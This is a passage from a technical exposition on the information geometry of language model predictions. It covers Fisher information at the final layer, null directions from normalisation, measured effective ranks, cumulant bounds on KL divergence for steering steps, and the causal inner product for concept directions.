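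Some step δ is therefore orthogonal to d but not to γ_mother − γ_father. This step changes the log-odds of "mother" against "father", yet δᵀFδ is zero. Minimizing δᵀFδ for a given shift in gender then gives no useful answer, because a step along any part of the concept direction outside the range of F can produce the shift while δᵀFδ stays zero. The closed-form solution of Wang and colleagues therefore assumes that the concept direction lies in the range, which they ensure in practice by adding a small multiple of the identity to the matrix.

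A real softmax would leave "mother" a little probability. Put "father" at (0, 0), "uncle" at (0, 1), "mother" at (1, 0) and "aunt" at (1, 1), so that the horizontal axis is gender, and let λ = (−10, 0). "Father" and "uncle" have almost exactly half the probability each, and "mother" and "aunt" have about 0.00002 each. The covariance is

F = [0.000045, 0; 0, 0.25].

The gender direction is no longer null, but a step along it costs about 5,500 times less than an equally long step from "father" towards "uncle". Raising the log-odds of "mother" against "father" by one unit, from −10 to −9, costs about 0.00003 nats, and this is correct, because the prediction really does barely change. (The ten-unit step that would make the two words equally likely is far too long for the quadratic form.)

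The entry is tiny because female relatives are improbable in this context. At λ = (0, 0), where all four words have probability ¼, the same unembedding vectors give a variance of 0.25 in both directions. Dropping directions with small eigenvalues as unimportant would therefore discard gender in the first context but keep it in the second.

### Before the final normalisation

So far the step has been applied to λ, the vector after the last normalisation. For the state h before it, some directions are exactly null whatever the unembedding vectors are. In symbols, RMSNorm is λ = g ⊙ h / r, with root mean square r, gain g and coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication ⊙. Doubling h doubles r as well, so λ stays the same. The derivative of λ with respect to h is

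N = (1/r) diag(g) (I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²),

which gives zero when applied to h itself. The Fisher information for h is NᵀFN, so pure rescaling is a null direction of it. (Implementations usually add a small constant inside the square root to avoid division by zero, which makes the direction very nearly null instead.)

In two dimensions with a gain of 2 on both coordinates, h = (−3, −3) has r = 3 and gives λ = (−2, −2), the context vector of the five-token example. There F has eigenvalue 0.120 along (1, 1) and 0.095 along (1, −1), so the prediction is more sensitive to moving λ along (1, 1), which changes its length. Moving h along (1, 1) does not affect the prediction, and the only nonzero eigenvalue for h, along (1, −1), is (2/3)² × 0.095 ≈ 0.042. At h = (−6, −6) the prediction is the same, but this eigenvalue is a quarter as large because a step of fixed length turns a longer vector through a smaller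 angle.

The null direction disappears if the divisor r stays at its original value, as in Xu's linear map. Stretching h by ten per cent then stretches λ by ten per cent, to (−2.2, −2.2), and changes the output by about 0.0048 nats. If r is recomputed, the output does not change. Two studies of the same direction in the same model can therefore reach different conclusions about whether it matters if they treat the divisor differently.

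Wang and colleagues note that LayerNorm has two null directions, the all-ones vector and the centred state. Subtracting the mean removes changes along the first, and rescaling removes changes along the second.

Wang and colleagues show that the directions lost to normalisation don't accumulate over the dozens of normalisation layers in a deep model. Inside a transformer layer, the normalisation sits on a branch whose output is added back to the unnormalised state, so a direction that the normalisation removes still passes through unchanged on the main path. The last normalisation has no path around it. If the derivative of every earlier layer is invertible, each earlier state has the same number of null directions as the state just before the last normalisation.

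### Measured spectra

The exact rank of F in a trained model is probably d or close to it in every context, so it is not very informative. Researchers instead report an effective rank, which counts the directions with substantial eigenvalues. It has several definitions, which can give very different values. In the table, ν_i are the eigenvalues, and the last column applies each definition to an idealised spectrum of 80 eigenvalues, 1, ½, ⅓, …, 1/80.

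| Effective rank | Formula | Five-token example | "Father" and "uncle" example | 1, ½, ⅓, …, 1/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rank | Σν_i / ν_max | 1.79 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Participation rank | (Σν_i)² / Σν_i² | 1.97 | 1.00 | 15.1 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ s_i log s_i), with s_i = ν_i / Σν_j | 1.99 | 1.00 | 34.0 |
| Damped dimension | Σ ν_i / (ν_i + α), with α = ν_max / 100 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 58.6 |

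Wang and colleagues prove that the best approximation of a matrix by a multiple of the identity has a relative error of √(1 − PR/d), where PR is the participation rank. Using this approximation would amount to measuring ordinary Euclidean length. The error is 12 per cent for the five-token example and 71 per cent for "father" and "uncle".

All these effective ranks depend on the coordinates, unlike the exact rank. Doubling the tokens' horizontal coordinates and halving that of λ changes no prediction, but it lowers the participation rank of the five-token example from 1.97 to 1.46. Effective ranks from different models are therefore only loosely comparable unless the researcher first puts the models into a common form.

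Wang and colleagues report the median entropy rank over contexts for three models, at layers before the last. They compute the rank from JᵀFJ, the Fisher information pulled back to the given layer.

| Model | d | Layer | Contexts | Entropy rank | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 3 | 100 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 100 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 9 | 100 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
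| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 11 | 100 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 8 | 126 | 4.25 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 16 | 117 | 5.63 | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 24 | 93 | 4.45 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 6 | 291 | 3.15 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 18 | 292 | 4.54 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 27 | 289 | 6.07 | 0.15% |

For GPT-2 Small they computed all 768 eigenvalues. The participation ranks run from about 6 to 34, well below the entropy ranks for the same matrices, and at every layer every multiple of the identity differs from the matrix by more than 97 per cent. The condition numbers (largest eigenvalue divided by smallest) lie between 5 × 10⁷ and 10⁸, but they deserve little weight. The last LayerNorm should produce an eigenvalue of exactly zero, which would make the ratio infinite, and the reported values are about what single-precision rounding error would produce in place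 of a zero.

The figures for the two 8B models are approximate. They use only the 1,000 most likely tokens and the 50 leading eigenvalues, which leaves out a tail that would raise the entropy rank. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the largest of the 50 eigenvalues is about 4,000 times the smallest, so each missing eigenvalue is at most about 1/4,000 of the largest. With 1,000 tokens, at most 949 eigenvalues are missing, and together they come to less than a quarter of the largest. By this rough bound, the tail would raise the entropy rank from 5.6 to about 24 in the worst case. That is still under one per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, so the concentration holds at least for the truncated predictions, though the exact figure is unreliable.

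The choice of contexts probably matters more. Wang and colleagues accepted a position in a text only if the model's three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from the concept being tested and together had at least 0.7 of the probability. Fewer than one scanned sequence in a hundred qualified. The covariance of three tokens alone has rank at most two, so the selection rule partly explains the low effective rank. It can't fully explain it, because the same rule gave ranks of up to 131 in GPT-2 Small.

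We also can't infer the rank or eigenvalues at the final layer from this table. The rank rises towards the output in GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama-3-8B, and the layers in between can increase or decrease each eigenvalue.

Few studies have measured F at the final layer. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, reports that its eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so that the twentieth is about half the tenth. This held over ranks 2 to 80 in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and across model families. Picozzi computed the spectra from the 512 most likely tokens, which covered 0.90 of the probability on average. The intended coverage was 0.99, which no context reached with 512 tokens and 94 per cent did not reach even with 1,024. A calculation with the full vocabulary reproduced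 the fit over the same ranks.

This decline is much slower than the one Wang and colleagues found in the 8B models. An inverse-rank spectrum cut off after 50 eigenvalues has an entropy rank of about 24, which is four to eight times their medians. The two results do not conflict, since the layers, contexts and coordinates all differ, but it isn't safe to assume that the entropy rank of F at the final layer is in the single digits.

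The inverse-rank pattern probably has a simple source. F is the sum of the matrices v_y v_yᵀ, where v_y = √p_y (γ_y − μ). If the vectors v_y were orthogonal, the eigenvalues would be their squared lengths, p_y‖γ_y − μ‖². In the five-token example, the squared lengths are 0.070, 0.070, 0.034, 0.023 and 0.018. They add up to 0.215, the sum of the two eigenvalues, as they must, but the individual values don't match because five vectors in a plane cannot all be orthogonal. Near-orthogonality is much easier to achieve in thousands of dimensions.

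Picozzi tested this prediction on nine models from five families, with 64 contexts for each. To remove the dependence on coordinates, Picozzi first transformed the centred unembedding matrix so that its columns were orthonormal. Over ranks 8 to 32, the predicted eigenvalues were typically within a factor of 1.15 to 1.23 of the measured ones, with no fitted parameters. In synthetic controls, the prediction failed when the token vectors were strongly aligned with each other. In a separate comparison of 14 models, the probabilities alone predicted the damped dimension better than the squared lengths did, but the squared lengths better predicted how fast the eigenvalues decline.

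The spectrum of F at the final layer seems to depend mainly on how the model spreads probability over tokens, and less on how the unembedding vectors are arranged. However, the evidence stops at rank 80. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, that leaves about 4,000 directions unmeasured, including all of the nearly null ones.

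## How large a step the quadratic approximation can describe

For the short step (0.1, 0) in the five-token example, the quadratic formula gave a value two per cent too low. Steps that noticeably change what a model writes are often much longer. For these longer steps, the error depends on how the logit changes are spread over likely and unlikely tokens.

### The divergence as the logarithm of an average

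Write s_y = δ·γ_y for the change that the step δ makes to the logit of token y, and s̄ = μ·δ for the average of these changes under p_λ. The exact identity then reads KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = A(λ+δ) − A(λ) − s̄. The difference between the two log-normalisers is itself the logarithm of an average over tokens drawn from p_λ:

A(λ+δ) − A(λ) = log [Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y) exp(s_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′)] = log E[exp(s)].

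Subtracting s̄ moves it inside the exponent, so

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = log E[exp(s − s̄)].

Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, derive the same identity and use it to study the GPT-2 and Pythia families of open language models. Because of the exponential, a token whose logit change is 5 above the average enters with a factor of 148, while one 5 below enters with a factor of 0.007.

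The logarithm of an average exponential has a standard series, whose coefficients are the cumulants of s. The second cumulant κ₂ is the variance. The third, κ₃, is the average cube of s − s̄ and measures how lopsided the changes are. The fourth, κ₄, is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. The series is

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/6 + κ₄/24 + …

and its first term is the quadratic formula. For the reverse divergence, let K(t) = log E[exp(ts)]. The forward divergence is K(1) − K′(0) and the reverse is K′(1) − K(1). Differentiating multiplies the n-th term by n, so the coefficient 1/n! becomes (n − 1)/n!:

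KL(p_λ+δ ‖ p_λ) = κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + κ₄/8 + …

The two directions of the KL divergence therefore first differ at third order, where the reverse term is twice the forward term. For the step (0.1, 0), the cubic terms are 0.000011 nats (forward) and 0.000022 nats (reverse). They account for nearly all of the gap between the quadratic value of 0.000537 and the exact values of 0.000548 (forward) and 0.000560 (reverse).

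For the step (1, 0) from (−2, −2), which is ten times as long, the quadratic formula underestimates the forward divergence by about a sixth and the reverse divergence by nearly a third.

| Divergence (nats) | κ₂ term only | With κ₃ | With κ₄ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.0537 | 0.0647 | 0.0656 | 0.0654 |
| Reverse | 0.0537 | 0.0757 | 0.0785 | 0.0772 |

Here κ₃ is positive, at 0.066, because the step raises the logits of a few unlikely tokens, while most of the probability is on tokens whose logits don't change. The opposite step, (−1, 0), has the same variance and the same quadratic value, but κ₃ changes sign and the exact forward divergence is 0.0438 nats. The exact divergence is larger than the quadratic value when the step moves towards unlikely tokens, and smaller when it moves away from them.

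Adding further cumulants improves the estimate only if the series converges. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) finds how far it converges by letting t take complex values. The average E[exp(ts)] is positive for every real t, but it can be zero at a complex t, where its logarithm has a singularity. A Taylor series converges only out to the distance of the nearest singularity. Let R be the largest s_y minus the smallest. If R is below π, then for every t with |t| ≤ 1 the phases of the terms fit into an arc shorter than a half-circle, so the terms can't cancel and the series converges. With two tokens, the exact condition is R < √(m² + π²), where m is the current gap between their logits.

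Sao studies weight updates during training, where the logits change only approximately in proportion to the step. For a step in λ, they change exactly in proportion, so the theorem applies without modification. In the five-token example, the series for a horizontal step from (−2, −2) converges up to a length of 4.0, beyond the guaranteed 3.14.

### Bounds from the spread of the logit changes

Convergence does not make the first term accurate. A bound on its error comes from following the variance along the step. K″(t) is the variance of s under the prediction at λ + tδ, and K‴(t) is its third cumulant there. No s_y lies further than R from the mean, so the average cube is at most R times the average square: |K‴(t)| ≤ R K″(t). The logarithm of the variance therefore changes at a rate of at most R, which gives

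e^(−Rt) κ₂ ≤ K″(t) ≤ e^(Rt) κ₂.

Taylor's theorem with its remainder in integral form gives the divergence as the integral of (1 − t) K″(t) from 0 to 1. Putting in the two limits and integrating shows that the exact divergence lies between

2(e^(−R) + R − 1)/R² and 2(e^R − R − 1)/R²

times the quadratic value κ₂/2. Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, proved bounds of this form for any convex function whose third derivative is at most a constant times its second. Bach needed them because the logistic loss flattens out for confident predictions, where the usual analysis gives very weak results. The log-normaliser A meets the same condition.

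The KL divergence also has an upper bound that does not depend on the current prediction. Values in an interval of length R have a variance of at most R²/4, whatever their probabilities. Replacing K″(t) with R²/4 in the integral gives KL ≤ R²/8, which is known as Hoeffding's lemma.

| R | Lower factor | Upper factor | Ceiling R²/8 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.967 | 1.034 | 0.00125 |
| 0.5 | 0.852 | 1.190 | 0.031 |
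| 1 | 0.736 | 1.437 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 2.195 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 6.20 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.117 | 69,423 | 32 |

The bounds guarantee that the quadratic value is within ten per cent of the exact divergence only when R is below about 0.28. At R = 4 they allow an error of several hundred per cent, and at R = 16 they are too loose to be useful. For the step (1, 0) from (−2, −2), R is 1, and the bounds put the divergence between 0.040 and 0.077 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.065.

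For long steps, a cruder bound is tighter than Hoeffding's. The average of exp(s − s̄) cannot exceed its largest value, so the divergence is at most R. The divergence therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the step, while the quadratic value grows with the square, so the quadratic formula is too high for very long steps. For a step of (16, 0) from (−2, −2), it gives 13.8 nats, and the exact value is 11.3.

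Bounds based on the length of the logit-change vector can be much looser than Hoeffding's when the vocabulary is large. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) uses KL ≤ ¼‖Δ‖², where Δ is the vector of logit changes. Hoeffding's bound is never larger than this, because R² is at most 2‖Δ‖². Suppose a step raises half of Llama-3.1-8B's 128,256 logits by ½ and lowers the rest by ½. Then R is 1 and Hoeffding's bound is 0.125 nats, while ¼‖Δ‖² is about 8,000 nats.

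Sao's bound on the error is additive instead of multiplicative. The third cumulant of a variable with spread R is at most R³/(6√3), so the quadratic value misses the forward divergence by at most 0.016 R³ nats and the reverse one by at most 0.032 R³. (Sao states the larger constant.) This bound is useful when the prediction is spread over several tokens, but very loose when one token has nearly all the probability. For the step (1, 0) from (−8, −8), the exact divergence is 0.00029 nats, and the permitted error is about 55 times that. Bach's factors apply to the current variance, and they place the same divergence between 0.00015 and 0.00030.

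### Confident predictions

At λ = (−8, −8), "king" has a probability of 0.999 and the horizontal variance is only 0.00042, so the quadratic value for the step (16, 0) is ½ × 16² × 0.00042 ≈ 0.054 nats. The exact divergence is 7.99 nats, about 150 times as large. The step (1, 0) from (−2, −2) has the same quadratic value, but the formula was only about 18 per cent too low for that step.

| Step from (−8, −8) | Probability of "king" afterwards | Exact KL (nats) | Quadratic value (nats) |
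|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.998 | 0.00029 | 0.00021 |
| (4, 0) | 0.979 | 0.018 | 0.0034 |
| (8, 0) | 0.495 | 0.70 | 0.013 |
| (12, 0) | 0.018 | 4.01 | 0.030 |
| (16, 0) | 0.0003 | 7.99 | 0.054 |

"King" starts 8 logits ahead of "queen", and the prediction hardly changes until the step has removed most of that lead. Once "queen" is ahead, each further unit of length lowers the log-probability of "king" by almost one nat. Since "king" had nearly all the probability at the start, the divergence rises at about the same rate and is close to a − 8 after a step of length a > 8. The quadratic formula uses only the variance at the start, which is roughly the small probability of the tokens other than "king", so it doesn't account for what happens when one of them overtakes "king".

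Adding higher cumulants doesn't help with the longest of these steps, (12, 0) and (16, 0). The series diverges for both because its nearest singularity is at a horizontal distance of 8.6.

Sao reports the same mismatch for weight updates. As a classifier becomes more confident, the curvature of its loss falls exponentially with the gap between its two largest logits, while the radius of convergence grows only linearly. A step size chosen from the curvature alone therefore becomes too large. Along 20 random directions in weight space, that step was about 10 times Sao's convergence bound early in training and about 460 times late in training. The networks were small, with at most ten classes, and Sao leaves open how the bound behaves for vocabularies of 50,000 or more.

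In a confident context, a small value of δᵀF(λ)δ can mean either that the prediction would stay the same however long the step was, or that a longer step in the same direction would change it. The quadratic form alone does not distinguish these cases, but R helps. If the step changes every logit by nearly the same amount, R is small, and so is the divergence, which is at most R²/8.

### Integrating the covariance along the path

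The exact divergence needs the covariance at every point on the way from λ to λ + δ. The integral used for the bounds, written with F, is

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀF(λ + tδ)δ dt.

The forward divergence weights F by 1 − t, so the early part of the path counts most. The reverse divergence uses the weight t instead, so the late part counts most. If F were constant along the path, both integrals would equal ½δᵀFδ.

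The horizontal variance rises from 0.00042 at (−8, −8) to 0.248 at the midpoint of the path to (8, −8), a nearly 600-fold increase, and then falls back symmetrically. Almost all of the divergence comes from the middle of the path. The trapezoidal rule, which joins sampled values by straight lines, estimates the divergence as 15.9 nats with two intervals, 9.1 with four and 8.01 with eight. The exact value is 7.99.

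At the final layer, the integral saves no work because two softmaxes, one at each end of the step, already give the exact divergence. There is therefore little reason to approximate the divergence for a single known step. The quadratic form is useful for questions about many steps at once, such as which direction disturbs the prediction least. Replacing F(λ) with the weighted average 2∫(1 − t)F(λ + tδ)dt gives the exact divergence for a given δ, but that average depends on δ. A steering method can avoid needing this average by taking short steps and recomputing F after each one.

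### The critical radius

Wang and colleagues give their own estimate of how far the quadratic value is reliable. It concerns a step δh in the hidden state of an intermediate layer, where G = JᵀFJ takes the place of F. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G on the subspace in which they look for a direction, and let C be a constant such that the terms beyond second order are at most C‖δh‖³ for all steps shorter than some r₀. The quadratic value is at least ½m‖δh‖². The higher-order terms are therefore at most a fraction η of it whenever

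‖δh‖ ≤ min{r₀, ηm/(2C)}.

Wang and colleagues call the right-hand side the critical radius. It is a worst-case guarantee because it combines the least curvature in any direction with the largest possible error in any direction.

The five-token example shows that the critical radius can be much smaller than necessary. The largest distance between two tokens is √2, so R is at most √2‖δ‖, and the error bound of 0.016 R³ gives C ≈ 0.045. With η = 0.1, the critical radius is 0.10 at (−2, −2) and 0.0004 at (−8, −8). Along the horizontal axis, the quadratic value stays within ten per cent up to lengths of about 0.47 in the first context and 0.31 in the second. The second length is more than 800 times the critical radius, because in the confident context (−8, −8) the true higher-order terms shrink along with the variance but the constant C does not. Bach's factors avoid this problem and guarantee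 ten per cent accuracy for every step shorter than about 0.2, in any direction and any context.

Wang and colleagues then tested steps beyond the critical radius. They built synthetic softmax models small enough to compute G, this radius and the best direction exactly. The best direction achieves a given change in a concept score at the lowest KL divergence. They compared it with the direction that minimises the quadratic form, in 300 cases for each of three model sizes, with a concept change of 0.1.

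| Model size | Step length ÷ critical radius | Cosine with the best direction | KL of the Euclidean step ÷ KL of the Fisher step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

All entries are medians. The direction was almost perfect at steps far beyond the critical radius, and steps that used Euclidean length as the penalty changed the prediction about twice as much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critical radius determines how accurate the KL value is, but not how useful the direction is.

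The distinction is sound, but this study is weak evidence for it. A step can exceed a worst-case radius a thousandfold and still have an accurate quadratic estimate of the KL, as the example at (−8, −8) nearly shows. A concept change of 0.1 is also small. The study reports how far the steps exceeded the radius but not the quadratic approximation's error at those steps, so the direction may have been accurate because the approximation was still accurate.

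### An accurate direction with an inaccurate value

The quadratic approximation can give the right direction for a step even when its KL value is wrong. Suppose a step δ changes a concept score by q·δ, for some vector q, and this change must equal ρ. The best step is the one that does this with the smallest KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ). The gradient of this KL with respect to δ is the shift in the mean unembedding vector, μ(λ+δ) − μ(λ), so at the best step the shift is parallel to q. The quadratic approximation replaces the shift with F(λ)δ. If F changes only by a scalar factor along the path from λ to λ+δ, the shift and F(λ)δ are parallel, and the approximation gives exactly the right direction.

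For the four words "father", "uncle", "mother" and "aunt", the quadratic approximation gives exactly the right direction even when its value is far too low. The two coordinates of a word drawn from the prediction are always independent, so F is diagonal everywhere and a purely horizontal step is always the best way to change gender. For the ten-unit step that makes male and female words equally likely, the quadratic value is 0.0023 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.69 nats, about 300 times larger.

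In the five-token example, the quadratic approximation gets the direction slightly wrong. Suppose a step from λ = (−2, −2) must raise the horizontal coordinate by 4. Minimising the quadratic form gives the step (4, −0.46), which moves slightly downwards to offset the rise in "Queen" and "the". The best step is (4, 0), because the mean at (2, −2) has the same vertical coordinate as at the start. The two directions are 6.6 degrees apart. The quadratic formula gives 0.85 nats for its own step, 39 per cent below the exact divergence of 1.39 nats. The best step has an exact divergence of 1.38 nats, so the error in direction adds less than one per cent.

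A small error in direction matters little because the objective is nearly flat close to the best step. The error can become large enough to matter when the relative sizes of F's entries change a lot along the path. For example, a token with negligible probability at λ may become likely halfway along and add variance in a new direction, which F computed at λ barely includes.

### Measurements on language models

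*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) compares the KL divergence predicted by the quadratic approximation with the observed divergence in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Shafran and Geva added vectors to the hidden state at about 60 per cent of each model's depth, along 64 random directions and at 14 lengths from 0.3 to 128. They report that the predicted divergence closely tracks the observed one across these lengths. This is a harder test than one at the final layer, since the layers in between also have to respond almost linearly.

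The lengths are Euclidean, so they don't show how large R became, and random directions are probably a favourable case for the quadratic approximation. If the logit changes under p_λ were normally distributed, every cumulant beyond the second would vanish and the quadratic formula would be exact at any length. A random direction in thousands of dimensions mixes so many coordinates that its logit changes may be fairly close to normal. A concept direction is more likely to change the logits of a few tokens much more than the rest. In the same models, Shafran and Geva computed concept directions by subtracting the average state of neutral texts from that of texts about a concept. The sensitivity of these directions, the standard deviation of the logit changes per unit of length, was 90 per cent higher than that of random directions.

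The same work gives some evidence of how often the confident-prediction failure occurs in steering. While the text stayed fluent, the 2.5 per cent of the vocabulary that was most likely before the intervention received about 94.5 per cent of the increase in probability. Steps small enough to keep the text fluent seldom raise a token from the far tail. But 2.5 per cent of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, many of which can have tiny probabilities, so a token 8 logits behind could still be among them.

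Viswanathan and Park measured the higher-order terms. For each position in a text, they computed the divergence of the model's prediction from the average prediction over all positions. They did this at every layer, using the tuned lens, which translates an intermediate state into next-token logits. Their logit changes therefore describe the large step from the prediction at one position to the average over the whole text.

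For one scientific text at layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, the second, third and fourth cumulants averaged 1.43, 0.98 and 0.62. Shuffling the order of the tokens left the second at 1.43 but lowered the third to 0.29 and the fourth to −0.13. The quadratic formula uses only the second cumulant, so it omits the terms that changed.

The size of those terms in nats depends on whether the listed cumulants are already divided by n!. The paper states that it divides the n-th cumulant by n! in all its results, which makes each number a term of the series. In that case, the cubic term for the ordinary text is 69 per cent of the quadratic one. If the listed figures are undivided cumulants, it is 23 per cent. Viswanathan and Park compute the odd cumulants for the logit differences in the opposite direction to the step, so their signs are reversed for the step. The cubic term therefore lowers the divergence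 here, and the quadratic value is likely to be too high for these steps.

The pattern across layers was similar for several texts and for GPT-2 models of different sizes. In ordinary text, the higher cumulants rose through the middle layers, levelled off and fell slightly near the output, while in shuffled text they stayed near zero. During the training of Pythia-160M, all the cumulants grew and then levelled off. Mathematical texts had lower second and third cumulants than web pages but higher sixth and seventh ones in the middle layers, so the order at which the series can safely be truncated may depend on the kind of text.

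## The causal inner product and its whitened covariance

The causal inner product is defined by a single matrix, the inverse of the vocabulary covariance C, which is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when every token counts equally. Park and colleagues proposed this inner product in a 2023 preprint on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions, and published it at ICML in 2024. They start from the fact that training leaves lengths and angles undetermined, then use the meanings of words, rather than the KL divergence, to choose an inner product.

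### Training leaves lengths and angles open

Take any invertible matrix B and any vector c. Replace every unembedding vector γ_y with Bγ_y + c and every context vector λ with B⁻ᵀλ, where B⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of B. The new logits are

(B⁻ᵀλ)·(Bγ_y + c) = λ·γ_y + (B⁻ᵀλ)·c.

The last term is the same for every token, so the predictions don't change, and neither does the training loss, which depends on the vectors only through the predictions. But the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them do change. In the five-token example, let B have rows (1, ½) and (0, 1), which moves the capitalised words to the right.

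| Quantity | Original coordinates | After applying B |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector | (−2, −2) | (−2, −1) |
| "queen" minus "king" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "King" minus "king" | (0, 1) | (½, 1) |
| Probability of "king" | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| Euclidean angle between the two differences | 90° | 63° |
| C | [0.2, 0; 0, 0.2] | [0.25, 0.1; 0.1, 0.2] |
| Angle under C⁻¹ | 90° | 90° |

The angle under C⁻¹ stays the same because B changes C to BCBᵀ and the factors of B cancel. F(λ) transforms in the same way, so this invariance is not unique to C.

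In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) study the converse question of how different two models can be if they make the same predictions. If the context vectors span the whole space and so do the differences between unembedding vectors, two models of the same dimension with identical predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map (and a shift of the unembedding vectors). Without these conditions, the models need to correspond only on certain subspaces, and a parallelogram of words in one may be distorted in the other. The condition on the unembedding vectors is the same one that makes F positive definite.

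However, training also depends on the initial weights and the optimiser, which may favour some coordinates over others, so the Euclidean angles in a trained model need not be random. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept that these angles are facts about one particular set of weights, but argue that researchers must show the angles are stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general.

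### Causal separability

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change in isolation, such as the gender of a noun. They consider only concepts with two values and define each by pairs of words that differ only in that value, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". A concept has a direction in the unembedding space if the differences between the unembedding vectors in each pair are all positive multiples of a single vector. The length of this vector is arbitrary, but its sign isn't, because male-to-female is the opposite of female-to-male.

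Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to French and Russian at once.

A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Park and colleagues impose this requirement because it seems reasonable, and the softmax does not imply it. They justify it partly by its consequence for steering.

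### From a concept direction to a steering vector

A concept direction is a difference between unembedding vectors, while a steering vector is a step in λ. Both have d components, but a change of coordinates multiplies the first by B and the second by B⁻ᵀ. Yao and colleagues prove that no nonzero linear rule for converting one kind of vector into the other works in all coordinate systems, so the conversion needs an inner product.

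The dot product of a step with a concept direction doesn't need one, because it is a change in log-odds and is the same in all coordinates. Let u_W be the direction of concept W. A steering vector t for W should satisfy

t·u_W > 0, and t·u_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from W.

If there are d − 1 separable concepts whose directions form a basis together with u_W, these conditions fix t up to its length. Let the matrix M define a causal inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv. Then Mu_W meets the conditions, because (Mu_W)·u_Z = ⟨u_W, u_Z⟩ = 0 and (Mu_W)·u_W = ⟨u_W, u_W⟩ > 0. So multiplying a concept direction by M gives its steering vector, and with M = C⁻¹ the rule is t = C⁻¹u_W. Park and colleagues need such a rule because word pairs are easy to find, but it is hard to find pairs of prompts that change only one concept in the next word.

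In the transformed coordinates of the table, the steering vector for the gender direction (1, 0) is C⁻¹(1, 0) = (5, −2.5). Adding a tenth of it to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 0.5 and does not change the log-odds of "King" against "king", since 0.5 × ½ − 0.25 × 1 = 0. A step of (0.5, 0) along the gender direction itself would raise the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 0.25.

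The guarantee is exact for steps of any length and from any context, because log-odds are linear in λ. The log-odds of W's word pairs rise in proportion to the step, and those of every separable concept stay constant. The theorem doesn't cover probabilities or tokens outside these pairs. Park and colleagues later addressed this weakness with a different method, dual steering.

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns a covariance into the identity. Here it replaces each γ_y with C^(−1/2)(γ_y − γ̄), where γ̄ is the unweighted average of the unembedding vectors, and each λ with C^(1/2)λ. In these coordinates the causal inner product is the ordinary Euclidean one, and concept directions and steering vectors coincide. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this result to put tokens and contexts in a single space.

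### From uniform sampling to the inverse of C

In principle, one could find M by estimating thousands of concept directions and solving for the matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they add the assumption that, for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept helps little in predicting its value on a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French barely helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They sample from the vocabulary because the two concepts might be correlated in running text, where French texts could be disproportionately about men.

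The derivation needs d mutually separable concepts with directions u₁, …, u_d that form a basis. Scale each direction to length one under the unknown product M, and let H be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Orthogonality then means

HᵀMH = I, so MH = H⁻ᵀ and M⁻¹ = HHᵀ.

Define the score of token y on concept i as (Mu_i)·γ_y, the dot product of the steering vector with the unembedding vector. The covariance of two scores over uniformly drawn tokens is u_iᵀMCMu_j. By the assumption this is zero whenever i and j differ, so HᵀMCMH is a diagonal matrix. Park and colleagues write it as D⁻¹, with positive entries. Substituting MH = H⁻ᵀ gives

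H⁻¹CH⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, so C = HD⁻¹Hᵀ.

If D is the identity, then C = HHᵀ = M⁻¹, and the causal inner product is uᵀC⁻¹v.

The uniform weights in C come only from the sampling assumption, which can fail in a real vocabulary. Suppose we add "Empress" to the five-token example, with the same unembedding vector as "Queen". Gender and capitalisation are still separable, because all four combinations exist. But capitalised words are now more often female than lower-case ones, so C is no longer a multiple of the identity. The cosine between the two concept directions under C⁻¹ is −0.17. Steering towards "queen" therefore lowers the log-odds of "King" against "king" by 0.17 for every unit it adds to the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

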